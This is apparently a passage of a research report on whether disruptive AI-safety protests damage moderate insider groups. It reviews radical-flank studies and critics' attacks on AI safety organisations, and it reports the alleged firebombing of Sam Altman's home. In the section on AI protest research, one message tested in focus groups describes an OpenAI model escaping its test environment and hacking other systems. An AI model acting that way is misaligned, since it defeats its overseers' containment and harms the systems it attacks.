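The researchers made up the groups in these experiments, but Social Change Lab studied real ones. In November 2022 the British climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing the gantries above it. YouGov surveyed 1,741 people just before the campaign and 1,415 of them again just afterwards. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent.

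That rise alone proves little, because COP27, the United Nations climate summit, was taking place at the same time and, as Social Change Lab accepts, could explain it. Social Change Lab's main evidence is that people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil increased more also tended to increase their support for Friends of the Earth more. Each extra point of awareness went with a rise of 0.09 points in support. Average awareness rose by only 0.21 points, so if both figures use the same scales, this would account for about 0.02 of the 0.06-point rise in the average support score. Climate Emergency Fund (2026), which finances disruptive protest, nevertheless cites a rise of 3.3 percentage points in support as evidence of a radical flank effect.

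Another weakness is that the survey asked about the two groups one after the other, which may have sharpened the contrast between them. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was not associated with more support for climate policies, and people who were initially unenthusiastic about moderate environmentalists tended to become slightly less supportive of those policies. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the survey, shares an author with the 2022 experiments, so the survey and the experiments are not fully independent.

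The result is also hard to apply to AI because the groups in the study were much better known. Before the motorway campaign, 87 per cent of respondents said they had heard of Just Stop Oil. Few people could name PauseAI, and even fewer could name the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, so most could not compare the two.

The main evidence against a benefit to moderates comes from France. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports an experiment with a representative sample of 8,001 people, almost five times as many as in Simpson and colleagues' larger study. Participants saw a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. The extreme actions reduced support for the group responsible, willingness to join the climate movement and support for climate policies, with larger drops for more extreme actions. The researchers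 found no evidence that a more moderate climate group benefited.

The French study found no gain in moderates' reputations, but this does not show that their reputations suffered. It suggests a different risk, that an insider group could keep its good reputation while its bill becomes less popular.

Other studies have reached different conclusions about that danger. Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports preliminary results from a British trial that used 100 real news articles about disruptive protests. The 2,573 people who read one were 3 per cent more likely than the 649 who read none to support a set of environmental policies (baseline 47 per cent), but 5 per cent less likely to call themselves environmentalists (baseline 54 per cent). Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes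 two smaller experiments, with 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain. Disruption turned participants against the activists, but the researchers found no evidence that it reduced support for the wider climate movement.

The climate studies show that disruptive protesters usually make themselves unpopular. Some found that moderates gain from the disruption and others did not, but none found that a moderate group lost support.

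### When the radicals are violent

The clearest signs of harm to peaceful groups come from research on real violence and sabotage. Farrer and Klein (2022), cited in Dasch and colleagues' review of earlier work, found that the Green Party received fewer votes near sites of environmental sabotage. Voters there seem to have punished a party for something other people did, which is very close to what the AI insiders fear. Muñoz and Anduiza (2019) found that an unexpected riot in Barcelona reduced support for the anti-austerity movement. Wasow (2020) studied black protest in the 1960s and found that violence shifted public debate from civil rights to "social control" and pushed some white voters towards the Republicans.

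However, Shuman and colleagues estimated that, after the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020, conservatives who lived near a mix of peaceful and violent protests were more supportive of the protesters' main policy goals.

In a 2015 study, Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock found that armed groups had no significant overall effect on the outcomes of mass nonviolent campaigns under way at the same time. One concern in this research is that violence keeps ordinary people away from the peaceful campaign, though low participation may also drive frustrated members to violence. Neither possibility has much to do with insider AI safety groups, which don't depend on mass participation (a think tank can work with twenty staff) and have no armed movement beside them.

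The voting studies are more relevant, but only to alleged crimes such as Kirchner's threat and the attempted firebombing of Altman's home, not to a march with a police permit. They also measure the reactions of voters, and an official who works on AI policy every week should find it easier than a voter does to distinguish a think tank from a person accused of such crimes, if she wants to.

### What moves politicians

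For *Demonstrating Power* (Wouters and Walgrave, 2017), researchers visited 269 Belgian politicians in their offices between March and May 2015. The group included members of the national and regional parliaments, twelve ministers and six party leaders. It made up 65 per cent of those approached, an unusually high response rate for politicians. Each politician watched two invented television reports, about a minute long, on a demonstration for better treatment of asylum seekers.

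The researchers made 32 versions of the report. The protest drew about 500 people in some versions and more than 5,000 in others. The demonstrators either all wanted the same thing or had come for different reasons, some about the asylum system and others about the war in Syria. They either behaved calmly or broke shop windows and scuffled with police, and they either had another march planned for the following week or had nothing planned. After each report, the politicians rated how much the protest interested them, how far they agreed with it and whether they would act on it, for example by asking a question in parliament.

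A protest's size and unity influenced the politicians most and affected all three ratings. Peaceful behaviour affected only how far they agreed with the protesters, and signs of commitment affected only how important they thought the issue was. The politicians' existing views on asylum mattered a great deal, but the protest's features had an additional effect, and the researchers found no sign that this effect was limited to politicians who were already sympathetic.

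By these standards AI protests have been weak. Even at its peak, the London march of February 2026 was much smaller than the smaller of the two Belgian crowds, and it had the same confused mix of causes that failed to persuade the politicians. A politician who saw it would probably have learned little about what voters wanted, but Wouters and Walgrave's results give no reason to think it would have put her off.

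Leuschner (2024), in *Experimental Evidence from Belgium on Local Politicians’ Engagement with Protests*, used crowds closer in size to those at the AI protests. In 2023 she asked 1,003 local politicians to imagine a housing protest by either 10 or 500 people. The protesters either chanted peacefully or included some who were squatting in an empty house and disturbing the neighbours. The politicians then rated on five-point scales how likely they would be to listen to the protesters, meet them or raise the issue in their party.

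Peaceful protest raised the average of these ratings by 0.25 points. A bigger crowd made politicians more likely to talk to party colleagues and to send police, but no more likely to listen to the protesters or meet them. A precise demand worked no better than a vague one. This is fairly good news for PauseAI, since a tiny but orderly protest did not make politicians less willing to meet the protesters.

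The squatting scenario is roughly equivalent to Stop AI's blocking of doors. Politicians on the left were as willing to listen to the squatters as to peaceful protesters, but those further to the right were less willing. Leuschner suspects that squatting marked the protesters as left-wing, so politicians on the left saw them as their own voters. Stop AI's methods might therefore hurt its standing most with Republicans, though findings about Flemish councillors may not apply to American senators. Politicians in both Belgian experiments also reported only what they would do, and they may be less receptive in practice.

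Studies of real decisions point in a similar direction. Walgrave and Vliegenthart, in *The Complex Agenda-Setting Power of Protest*, followed 25 issues in Belgium from 1993 to 2000 and found that demonstrations affected how much attention an issue received in parliament, government and legislation. Wouters and Walgrave mention two American examples. Larger peace demonstrations sped up action in Congress during the Vietnam War, and women's protests with a focused message were more likely to get Congress's attention. Olzak and Ryo (2007), in *Organizational Diversity, Vitality and Outcomes in the Civil Rights Movement*, found that black civil rights organisations were more likely to get the policies they wanted when the movement used a wider range of tactics, while a wider range of goals led to more protests. This fits the experimental finding that tactics matter more than demands, but it describes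 the success of a whole movement and does not show whether its moderates gained access.

Climate Emergency Fund cites a 2009 study by Susan Olzak and Sarah Soule as showing that environmental protest won more attention from legislators, but Wouters and Walgrave list the same study among those that found little or no effect from frequent protest.

All these studies are about how politicians respond to protesters or to their cause. None tests whether a politician who disliked a protest then became less willing to meet a research institute working on the same issue. The studies therefore don't test blame or penalty, the last two of the three steps required for protests to damage the insiders.

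### Research on AI protest

No experiment or survey published up to December 2026 appears to measure how AI protest affects the reputation of insider groups with officials or the public. In the closest study, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women, who gave moment-by-moment reactions to messages about AI risk. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one argument for safety guardrails worked with all of them. It began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then described an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and only then turned to catastrophe.

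This suggests that concern about extreme risks doesn't have to put off either side if the speaker leads up to it. However, the focus groups consisted of ordinary voters rather than policymakers, and they were reacting to the words, not to protesters.

### Whether moderates have to look distinct

The studies are consistent with Leicht's condition that audiences must see moderates and radicals as clearly separate, but they do not test it. Simpson and colleagues gave their two groups different names and told participants they were different organisations. Dasch and colleagues' American article also described the anti-fracking movement as split over tactics. In the motorway survey, Friends of the Earth was decades older than Just Stop Oil and already had its own reputation. The moderates gained in most of these cases, but none of the studies included a comparison case in which the two groups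 looked like one.

Simpson and colleagues found a statistical hint of guilt by association in the climate experiment. Once they controlled for participants' belief that other people supported the moderates, the remaining direct effect of radical tactics on support was negative. They warned that opponents could erase the benefit to moderates by linking them to the radicals. Social Change Lab expressed a similar reservation when it presented the Just Stop Oil results to an EA audience worried about tainting a field. It said the benefit might be greatest in large movements, where people can easily distinguish radicals from moderates.

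Researchers could test Leicht's claim about shared funders directly and at little cost by repeating the climate experiment and telling half the participants that one foundation funds both groups. If that half supported the moderates less than the other half did, the result would support his claim. None of the studies described here did this, so the claim remains a reasonable guess.

If he is right, the Future of Life Institute has the most to lose, because it both lobbies and funds protest. Epoch AI has much less to lose, because its main funder has avoided association with the protesters. But an official would have to know both facts to treat the two organisations differently, and one who knows almost nothing about AI safety may group both with the protesters.

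## What critics of AI safety groups cited before April 2026

Critics who want to discredit a think tank have good reason to link it to protesters if they think officials will believe them. The cases below are the most widely reported attacks on AI safety groups by investors, officials, AI executives and journalists between June 2023 and March 2026, plus the few in which a critic mentioned marches, blockades or hunger strikes.

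### Andreessen's bootleggers

On 6 June 2023, Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published an early and influential attack on people warning about AI. *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) used an old idea from economics to sort them into "Baptists" and "bootleggers". Baptists sincerely believe that new rules will prevent a disaster, as many supporters of Prohibition did in the 1920s. Bootleggers profit from the rules, as smugglers did once alcohol was illegal. Andreessen thought the bootleggers of AI were chief executives who wanted the government to shield a cartel of approved companies from start-ups and open-source rivals. He added that some apparent Baptists were bootleggers too, because universities, think tanks and activist groups gave them salaries or grants to attack AI. He wrote that AI safety experts and risk researchers were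 "paid to be doomers".

He also accused the true believers of wanting extreme measures, up to military airstrikes on data centres, and compared them to California's cults, some of which have ended in violence and death. The reference to airstrikes came from a Time article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre.

PauseAI had held its first demonstrations only a few weeks earlier, and Andreessen did not cite them as a reason for thinking AI safety advocates were paid, self-serving or fanatical. He held that view before the protests could have influenced it much.

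Alan Jacobs, who published an annotated copy of Andreessen's essay, objected that Andreessen treated Yudkowsky as representative when he was "scarcely a typical critic of AI." Andreessen was using guilt by association, but he linked critics to a writer rather than a protester. Jacobs also followed one of Andreessen's links to people supposedly paid to attack AI and found a Stanford research project that had reported many benefits as well as some causes for concern.

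In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, and several reports suggested that worries about safety were behind it. Lichtenberg (2023), in *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*, described how Andreessen reposted a thread started by another entrepreneur, Matt Parlmer, who told "doomer people" that they had "shot your shot with this ridiculous stunt" and would not be welcome in polite company for some time. The account Beff Jezos replied that nobody would trust effective altruists or doomers again, and advised companies to keep them off their boards. The "stunt" was a vote by company directors, so these critics were blaming insiders for discrediting the movement.

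### Open Philanthropy's fellows in Congress

On 13 October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an investigation of the Horizon fellowships. It reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had three main lieutenants on AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed requiring companies to have a licence to develop advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

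The article also described ties to AI labs. Dustin Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, an Open Philanthropy official held one of the four seats on Anthropic's board, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that spring for work on AI and biosecurity. In April Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, had emailed allies a detailed licensing plan and asked them to keep it off the public internet. He said he had shared the plan with about 40 congressional staffers.

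The sharpest critics in the article came from universities and a watchdog group, not the industry, and none of them complained about protests. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University professor who had co-written the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, wanted Congress to deal with harms such as bias and misinformation. They thought Open Philanthropy's money was pushing those subjects aside, and that licensing would entrench the biggest AI companies. Venkatasubramanian called the focus on catastrophe "speculative science fiction". Tim Stretton of the watchdog, the Project On Government Oversight, said the fellowships were a conflict of interest.

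Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, replied that it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows. He called the idea that it was acting for financial gain "misguided", and said rules for frontier models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic more than smaller companies. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Horizon and Open Philanthropy both denied screening applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk, but Politico cited an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 that said the programme would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. It also said candidates did not have to hold any particular worldview.

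Congressional offices mostly stood by their fellows. Blumenthal's spokesperson said the senator made his own policy decisions, and Senator Martin Heinrich's spokesperson said the office benefited from fellows with varied experience. The Senate Commerce Committee had already hired its fellow full-time. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, made the strongest criticism of anyone with a political background. He thought the arrangement looked like an attempt to hide the fellows' ties to Open Philanthropy and the AI companies. Fortune (2023) repeated the charge within days, describing the influence as covert, and the Washington Examiner later raised it again with the same complaint from Stretton.

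### The House Science Committee's letter

A tougher official reaction came two months later, when six leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency setting up the US AI Safety Institute. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2023) lists the signatories, three Democrats and three Republicans. One of them, Jay Obernolte, co-wrote the draft federal bill on frontier AI in 2026.

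Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* reports that NIST staff told the committee in November that they planned to fund AI safety research at two outside groups without any apparent competition. The lawmakers complained about this lack of openness and warned that AI safety researchers often "hide behind secrecy" and "fail to provide evidence of their claims". A NIST spokesperson replied that the agency was exploring a competitive process and had not made any decisions.

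Here, serving officials from both parties doubted the quality of insiders' research, which matters more for standing than a rude post by an investor. The lawmakers' stated complaints, about scientific standards and procurement, fit none of the six grounds listed earlier. The letter named no organisation and did not mention effective altruism. Politico's two anonymous sources, an AI researcher and a policy professional at a large tech company, identified RAND as one of the intended recipients and said its Open Philanthropy money worried the committee. The claim that RAND was a recipient is plausible, because the letter's footnotes cited a RAND report as an example of work that had not been peer reviewed. The sources' account of the committee's motives is harder to trust, since one source worked for a company with an interest in who advises the government.

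### The campaign against SB 1047

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of very large AI models to take safety measures. The Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, which gave opponents an insider group to attack by name. Most opponents who attacked the group, and not just the bill, criticized its donors.

Fortune (2024) reported in July that Garry Tan, chief executive of the start-up investor Y Combinator, had responded to a list of SB 1047's EA-linked supporters with "EA just doing EA things." Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* claimed that doomers led almost all the groups working on AI policy, and that most of these people and their money came from effective altruism. It called Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety, the bill's intellectual driving force. From the New World, a newsletter whose author belonged to a group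 that opposed the bill, linked the Center to Sam Bankman-Fried, Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, and called the bill "a microcosm of Doomer influence".

Supporters responded mainly by defending the bill's contents. According to The Nation (2024), state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said it would do none of the apocalyptic things critics predicted. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who backed the bill, expected that the feared damage to AI development would never appear. Neither reply addressed who had paid for the campaign.

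By this time, the bill's opponents had some protests they could cite. PauseAI had demonstrated in thirteen countries in May 2024, and in September, while Governor Gavin Newsom was considering the bill, Stop AI blocked the road and then the entrance at OpenAI in San Francisco. Opponents could easily, though unfairly, have linked the bill's sponsor to the Stop AI protesters. But few people had heard of Stop AI in 2024, so opponents may have chosen not to make the link or may not have known about the group.

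### Anthropic, OpenAI and the subpoenas

A year later, Stop AI's co-founder Guido Reichstadter spent 30 days on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office. Shortly afterwards, on 14 October 2025, White House AI adviser David Sacks responded to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, writing that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that Sacks also held the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy".

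His charge rested on lab ties. The hunger strike would have been awkward for him to cite, because he was arguing that fear of AI served Anthropic's commercial interests, and the striker was a frightened man refusing food to make Anthropic stop. Albergotti thought that treating AI safety as a commercial tactic was convenient for people who want AI to advance as fast as possible. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected the accusation and stressed that he agreed with Vice President JD Vance that AI should benefit people. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, also reported support from Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn.

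In a separate dispute with its nonprofit critics, OpenAI had served two subpoenas in early August, one on Encode AI and one on its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. Calvin said a sheriff delivered his at home. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports his account that OpenAI wanted, among other things, his communications with California lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees about SB 53, a California AI transparency law. Encode had supported the law and criticised OpenAI's plan to restructure itself.

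Calvin made this public on 10 October. He claimed that OpenAI was using intimidation to undermine SB 53 (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*). He believed the company's lawsuit against Elon Musk was a pretext. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, played down the subpoenas as routine fact-finding in the company's legal fight with Musk (Krietzberg, 2025, *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield*).

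Kwon's defence implied that OpenAI suspected Encode might have some connection with Musk, who runs a rival AI company. That is closest to the charge of lab ties, but as Calvin pointed out, it doesn't explain very well why OpenAI needed his messages to lawmakers about a transparency law. No company had more experience of protest than OpenAI. Stop AI had repeatedly blocked its entrance, and four of the group's members went on trial over the blockades ten days after Calvin's post. But Kwon's explanation gave no hint that OpenAI thought Encode had anything to do with Stop AI.

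### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 Sacks widened his accusation from one company to the whole movement. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports a post in which Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a network he said effective altruist billionaires had funded. He cited a poll in which 83 per cent of Chinese respondents and 39 per cent of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, and attributed the gap to "propaganda money".

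The poll can't show that, because China and the United States differ in many ways besides how much Moskovitz has spent in them. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the fears the billionaires talk about. He also described the movement as "more fragmented and less sinister" than its critics claimed. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and wanted society to get the benefits too.

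Sacks took his evidence from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who has spent years mapping the organisations concerned with extinction risk. She traces much of their money to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Bankman-Fried, and concludes that they form a top-down movement, not a grassroots one. Roytburg gives her total as more than $1 billion, and Weiss-Blatt put it at $1.6 billion in a December 2024 article for the website Techdirt, where she has written regularly about the subject. In another Techdirt article, *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, Weiss-Blatt (2026) accused a documentary of making extreme doomers look respectable.

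A footnote to that article shows how she reached her total. About $780 million came from Open Philanthropy, under headings that included "Global Catastrophic Risks", a category wider than AI. Another $665 million came from FLI's sale of a single cryptocurrency donation. Together these make up about 90 per cent of the total. The money and the dependence on a few donors are real, but the $665 million is what FLI received, not what it spent on persuasion, and the combined sum does not show that the hundreds of groups on her map worked to a common plan. Such totals depend heavily on what the compiler includes. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) reported that by May 2026 the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, had reached $5.9 billion over six years by also counting donations to left-of-centre politics.

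Sacks's complaint was much the same as Politico's two years earlier, except that he accused the billionaires of buying public opinion as well as congressional staff. Roytburg's account of it mentions no march, blockade or hunger strike. One reason may be that protests did not suit Sacks's claim that ordinary people did not really dislike AI. Unpaid protesters are evidence that some of them do, unless he could show that a billionaire had sent them.

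By the spring, tech-backed political action committees were making a similar case. They accused "doomers" of holding back American progress and promoting rules that would favour Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a group that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, said policymakers had come to see AI safety as something either to embrace or, in the Trump administration's case, to resist. She blamed the money pouring into the opposing camps. Her comment is one of the few from an outsider on how officials' attitudes had changed.

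### Humans First

In March 2026 Sacks attacked Humans First, a group that was trying to build a popular movement. Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal of the Center for AI Safety had incorporated it in January, and the Center helped set it up and lent it money. It launched as a nonpartisan organisation with a conservative wing under Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who helped organise the rally before the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, and a left wing under Alexander McCoy, who had organised events for Kamala Harris.

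About 75 people attended a Humans First meeting in a New York church that month. Half an hour after it began, Sacks shared an essay about the group and called it "a censorship power play" in a post that got more than 21 million views. Musk, whom Lichtenberg had described in 2023 as leading the doomers, called the essay "troubling", according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*.

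Sacks's phrase came from *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, an essay in The Dossier by the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel. Schachtel argued that conservatives distrust effective altruism because its donors are Bay Area progressives, so the movement had built a group that did not look like its own. He pointed out that the Center for AI Safety had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving and that the Humans First website did not name the group's founders. He also wrote that FLI's president, Max Tegmark, had courted Joe Allen, a colleague of Steve Bannon's who became a co-founder of Humans First.

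Much of this was accurate. The Center had set up the group, and the group had not publicized this. The charge of censorship was much weaker, because Humans First's main campaign at the time was to get politicians to refuse donations from big AI companies, which has nothing to do with what chatbots may say.

Allen responded to the accusations by telling NBC News that he had "not been head-hunted and stooged" and that any attempt to control him would fail. Jeremy Ornstein, one of the organisers, confirmed the Center's role and said Humans First would repay the loan from donations. The Center denied that effective altruism had secretly used it to plant conservative activists, adding that "the less influence [effective altruism] has on AI safety, the better". Kremer later told the Washington Examiner that the group had taken no money from Moskovitz and that she did not know who he was.

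In April, Humans First became a purely conservative organisation chaired by Kremer, and Allen left. Kremer said the left and right were too different to work together. According to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, the astroturfing charge played a significant part in this, though it was mostly confined to X and private conversations in Washington. The article also reported that Humans First had still not repaid the loan by August and would not say how large it was.

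Anton Leicht had predicted this charge of astroturfing six months earlier, and it came almost as soon as the movement appeared. He also expected a movement to damage the insiders' reputation, but in this case most of the damage was to the movement's own reputation. The activists had held town halls and done nothing disreputable, and Sacks's side attacked them because of the insiders and donors behind them. The Center for AI Safety did get more hostile attention than it would have had it not founded Humans First, but Schachtel's objection was that the Center had hidden its role.

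Humans First also remained active after the attack. In May, more than 60 Trump supporters, including Bannon, signed its letter asking the president to have powerful AI models examined and approved before release. Kremer was still meeting members of Congress in late July.

### Critics who did cite protest

Weiss-Blatt provided the clearest example of a critic citing protests. In December 2025, two weeks after the alleged threat by Sam Kirchner that led OpenAI to lock down its offices, she published a Techdirt article presenting the case as a warning about doomer rhetoric. She detailed Stop AI's record, including the blockades of September and October 2024, the arrests of February 2025, Reichstadter's hunger strike and a public defender's serving of a subpoena on Altman at a theatre in November 2025. She quoted Kirchner saying that a criminal record does not matter if everyone will soon be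 dead.

She also linked the protesters to better-known people, arguing that talk of imminent doom can radicalise vulnerable followers. Her main example of someone who had set the tone was Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. This is the closest any critic in this period came to what the insiders feared, because she used the conduct of protesters who block doors as an argument against ideas that research organisations had spread.

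But Weiss-Blatt, one of the movement's most persistent critics, had spent years linking its organisations together, and she made an exception of Stop AI, the group that broke the law. She wrote that, unlike most organisations worried about extinction, it had no money from effective altruist billionaires and ran on volunteers. In a footnote, she told readers not to confuse it with PauseAI or ControlAI. The alleged threat prompted her article, and she did not hold the blockades against any think tank or lobby group.

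Her December 2024 article is a weaker example. It covered the $1.6 billion and SB 1047, but mentioned PauseAI and Stop AI only to say that both prohibited violence and should condemn it more strongly. When she attacked the documentary in April 2026, she objected to Yudkowsky's comments about airstrikes, a proposal for a 20-year pause, and a $500,000 grant from FLI to the Center for Humane Technology, whose co-founder appears in the film. She did not bring up the blockades again.

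Two more examples came slightly later, after Humans First began organising protests against data centres. In May 2026 Nathan Leamer, who speaks for a campaign group allied with the AI industry, said that nobody was better than Kremer at "storming buildings and rallying people to extreme causes". In *Fake MAGA?*, a Daily Wire article, Berrien accused Humans First of using a "leftist network" to set up its demonstrations. Both attacks were on the organisation that was protesting. They suggest that critics will mention protest once a well-connected group does enough of it, and will still ask who is behind it.

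### The cases compared

| Date | Critic | Charge | Grounds | Was protest part of the charge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Andreessen | Doomers are paid, fanatical or seeking a cartel | Lab ties, extreme statements | No |
| October 2023 | Raji, Venkatasubramanian and Stretton | Donors are steering Congress through its staff | EA funding, lab ties | No |
| November 2023 | Parlmer, in a thread Andreessen reposted | Doomers discredited themselves by firing Altman | None of the six: boardroom conduct | No |
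| December 2023 | Leaders of the House Science Committee | AI safety research is secretive and poorly supported | None of the six: research quality | No |
| July to September 2024 | Tan, Pirate Wires and From the New World | SB 1047 is an effective altruist project | EA funding | No |
| December 2024 | Weiss-Blatt | A rich movement is spreading panic | EA funding, extreme statements | Protest groups named, but only over violence |
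| October 2025 | Sacks | Anthropic uses fear to get rules that suit it | Lab ties | No |
| October 2025 | Kwon | Critics may have links to Musk (implied) | Lab ties | No |
| November 2025 | Sacks | Billionaires have bought public distrust of AI | EA funding | No |
| December 2025 | Weiss-Blatt | Doomer rhetoric radicalises people | Extreme statements, street protest, violence | Yes, against Stop AI and the movement's rhetoric |
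| March 2026 | Sacks and Schachtel | Humans First is an effective altruist front | EA funding, partisan ties | No |

The cases are not independent. Sacks, the White House's adviser, relied on Weiss-Blatt for one attack and on Schachtel for another, so a few writers who specialise in tracing funding strongly influenced what he complained about. If one of them had specialised in protest movements, the last column might look different.

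Choosing attacks that made the news also favours certain kinds of charge, because reporters are more likely to cover a claim about hidden billionaires than an adviser's dislike of hunger strikers. The table mostly omits remarks in meetings, podcasts and minor social media posts, where an official would be most likely to mention a protest in passing. All the cases are American. The only policymakers among the critics were Sacks and the House Science Committee's leaders, so the table is better evidence of which arguments reached officials than of what officials thought.

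Timing also limits this evidence. Four of the eleven rows date from 2023, before Stop AI began its blockades in September 2024. The biggest marches in London and San Francisco took place only in the last five weeks of the period, so critics had little time to cite them before a man allegedly threw a firebomb at Altman's home in April 2026.

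## Who was blamed for the attack on Sam Altman's home

Violence gave critics a much better opportunity than any march did to hold protesters' conduct against the rest of the AI safety movement. In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its offices because of an alleged threat from a co-founder of Stop AI. In April 2026, a man who had posted in PauseAI's online forum allegedly tried to kill Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Within two days, a White House adviser blamed "doomers".

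### The lockdown and the firebombing

Shortly before 11 a.m. on 21 November 2025, San Francisco police took a call about a man threatening people near OpenAI's offices. Callers said Sam Kirchner, whom Stop AI had just expelled, had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people", according to Goldman. OpenAI told its staff to stay inside and sent them three photographs of the suspect. WIRED quoted an internal message that described him as "from StopAI", although he had announced hours earlier that he no longer belonged to the group. Stop AI said Kirchner had assaulted a member who refused to give him access to funds. The victim feared Kirchner might get a weapon, but the group knew of no specific threat. Kirchner was still missing in mid-April 2026.

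Prosecutors say that at about 3:30 a.m. on 10 April 2026, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco and set fire to the top of the driveway gate. He then allegedly travelled three miles to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break in with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Police arrested him there. No one was injured. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026), he was carrying kerosene, a lighter and a document that referred to humanity's "impending extinction" by AI, described a plan to kill Altman and appeared to name the heads of other AI companies.

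Moreno-Gama faces eight state charges, including two counts of attempted murder, and denied them all on 5 May. A judge then kept him in custody as a danger to the public, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home*. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) lists the federal charges as attempted destruction of property with explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm.

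In June, police were trying to identify a young woman who they thought might have helped the accused man. She had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis. No trial had tested either side's account by 8 July, when a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*).

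### Moreno-Gama's connection to PauseAI and Stop AI

Moreno-Gama joined PauseAI's public server on Discord, a chat platform, about two years before the attack. According to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), he posted 34 messages there. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators warned him about one they judged ambiguous. PauseAI said he had no role in the organisation, joined no campaigns and attended no events. Goldman quotes a message from 3 December 2025: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." This could be a call for violence or for lawful action such as writing to Congress.

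His contact with Stop AI was briefer. The group said that he introduced himself on its public forum, asked "Will speaking about violence get me banned?", received a firm yes and never posted again. His plainest reported remark about violence came outside both forums, when he talked online to the hosts of an AI podcast about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", according to Duffy's *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*. The phrase refers to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of murdering the head of a health insurer.

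By contrast, Garry Tan, the Y Combinator chief executive who had attacked SB 1047 as an EA project, called Moreno-Gama a "PauseAI member" who had held six "community roles" in the group (Tan, 2026, *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*).

Tan and PauseAI may both be right about the roles. A Discord role is a label on a user's account, which can grant a moderator's powers or just mark a country or an interest. Tan did not say what the six roles were. Anyone could join the server, and unless the roles involved real responsibilities, they would not make Moreno-Gama a member in any ordinary sense or contradict PauseAI's statement that he had no role in the organisation.

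Tan also accused PauseAI of deleting the suspect's messages after the attack. PauseAI said a moderator had begun removing them, as usual when banning a user, but stopped once the group realised that investigators might need them. Tan also made the more serious accusation that moderators had once deleted another user's warning about violent talk on the server. PauseAI's statement did not address this. If this is true, PauseAI moderated its chat server badly, but that would not be an effect of its demonstrations.

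### Blame for words

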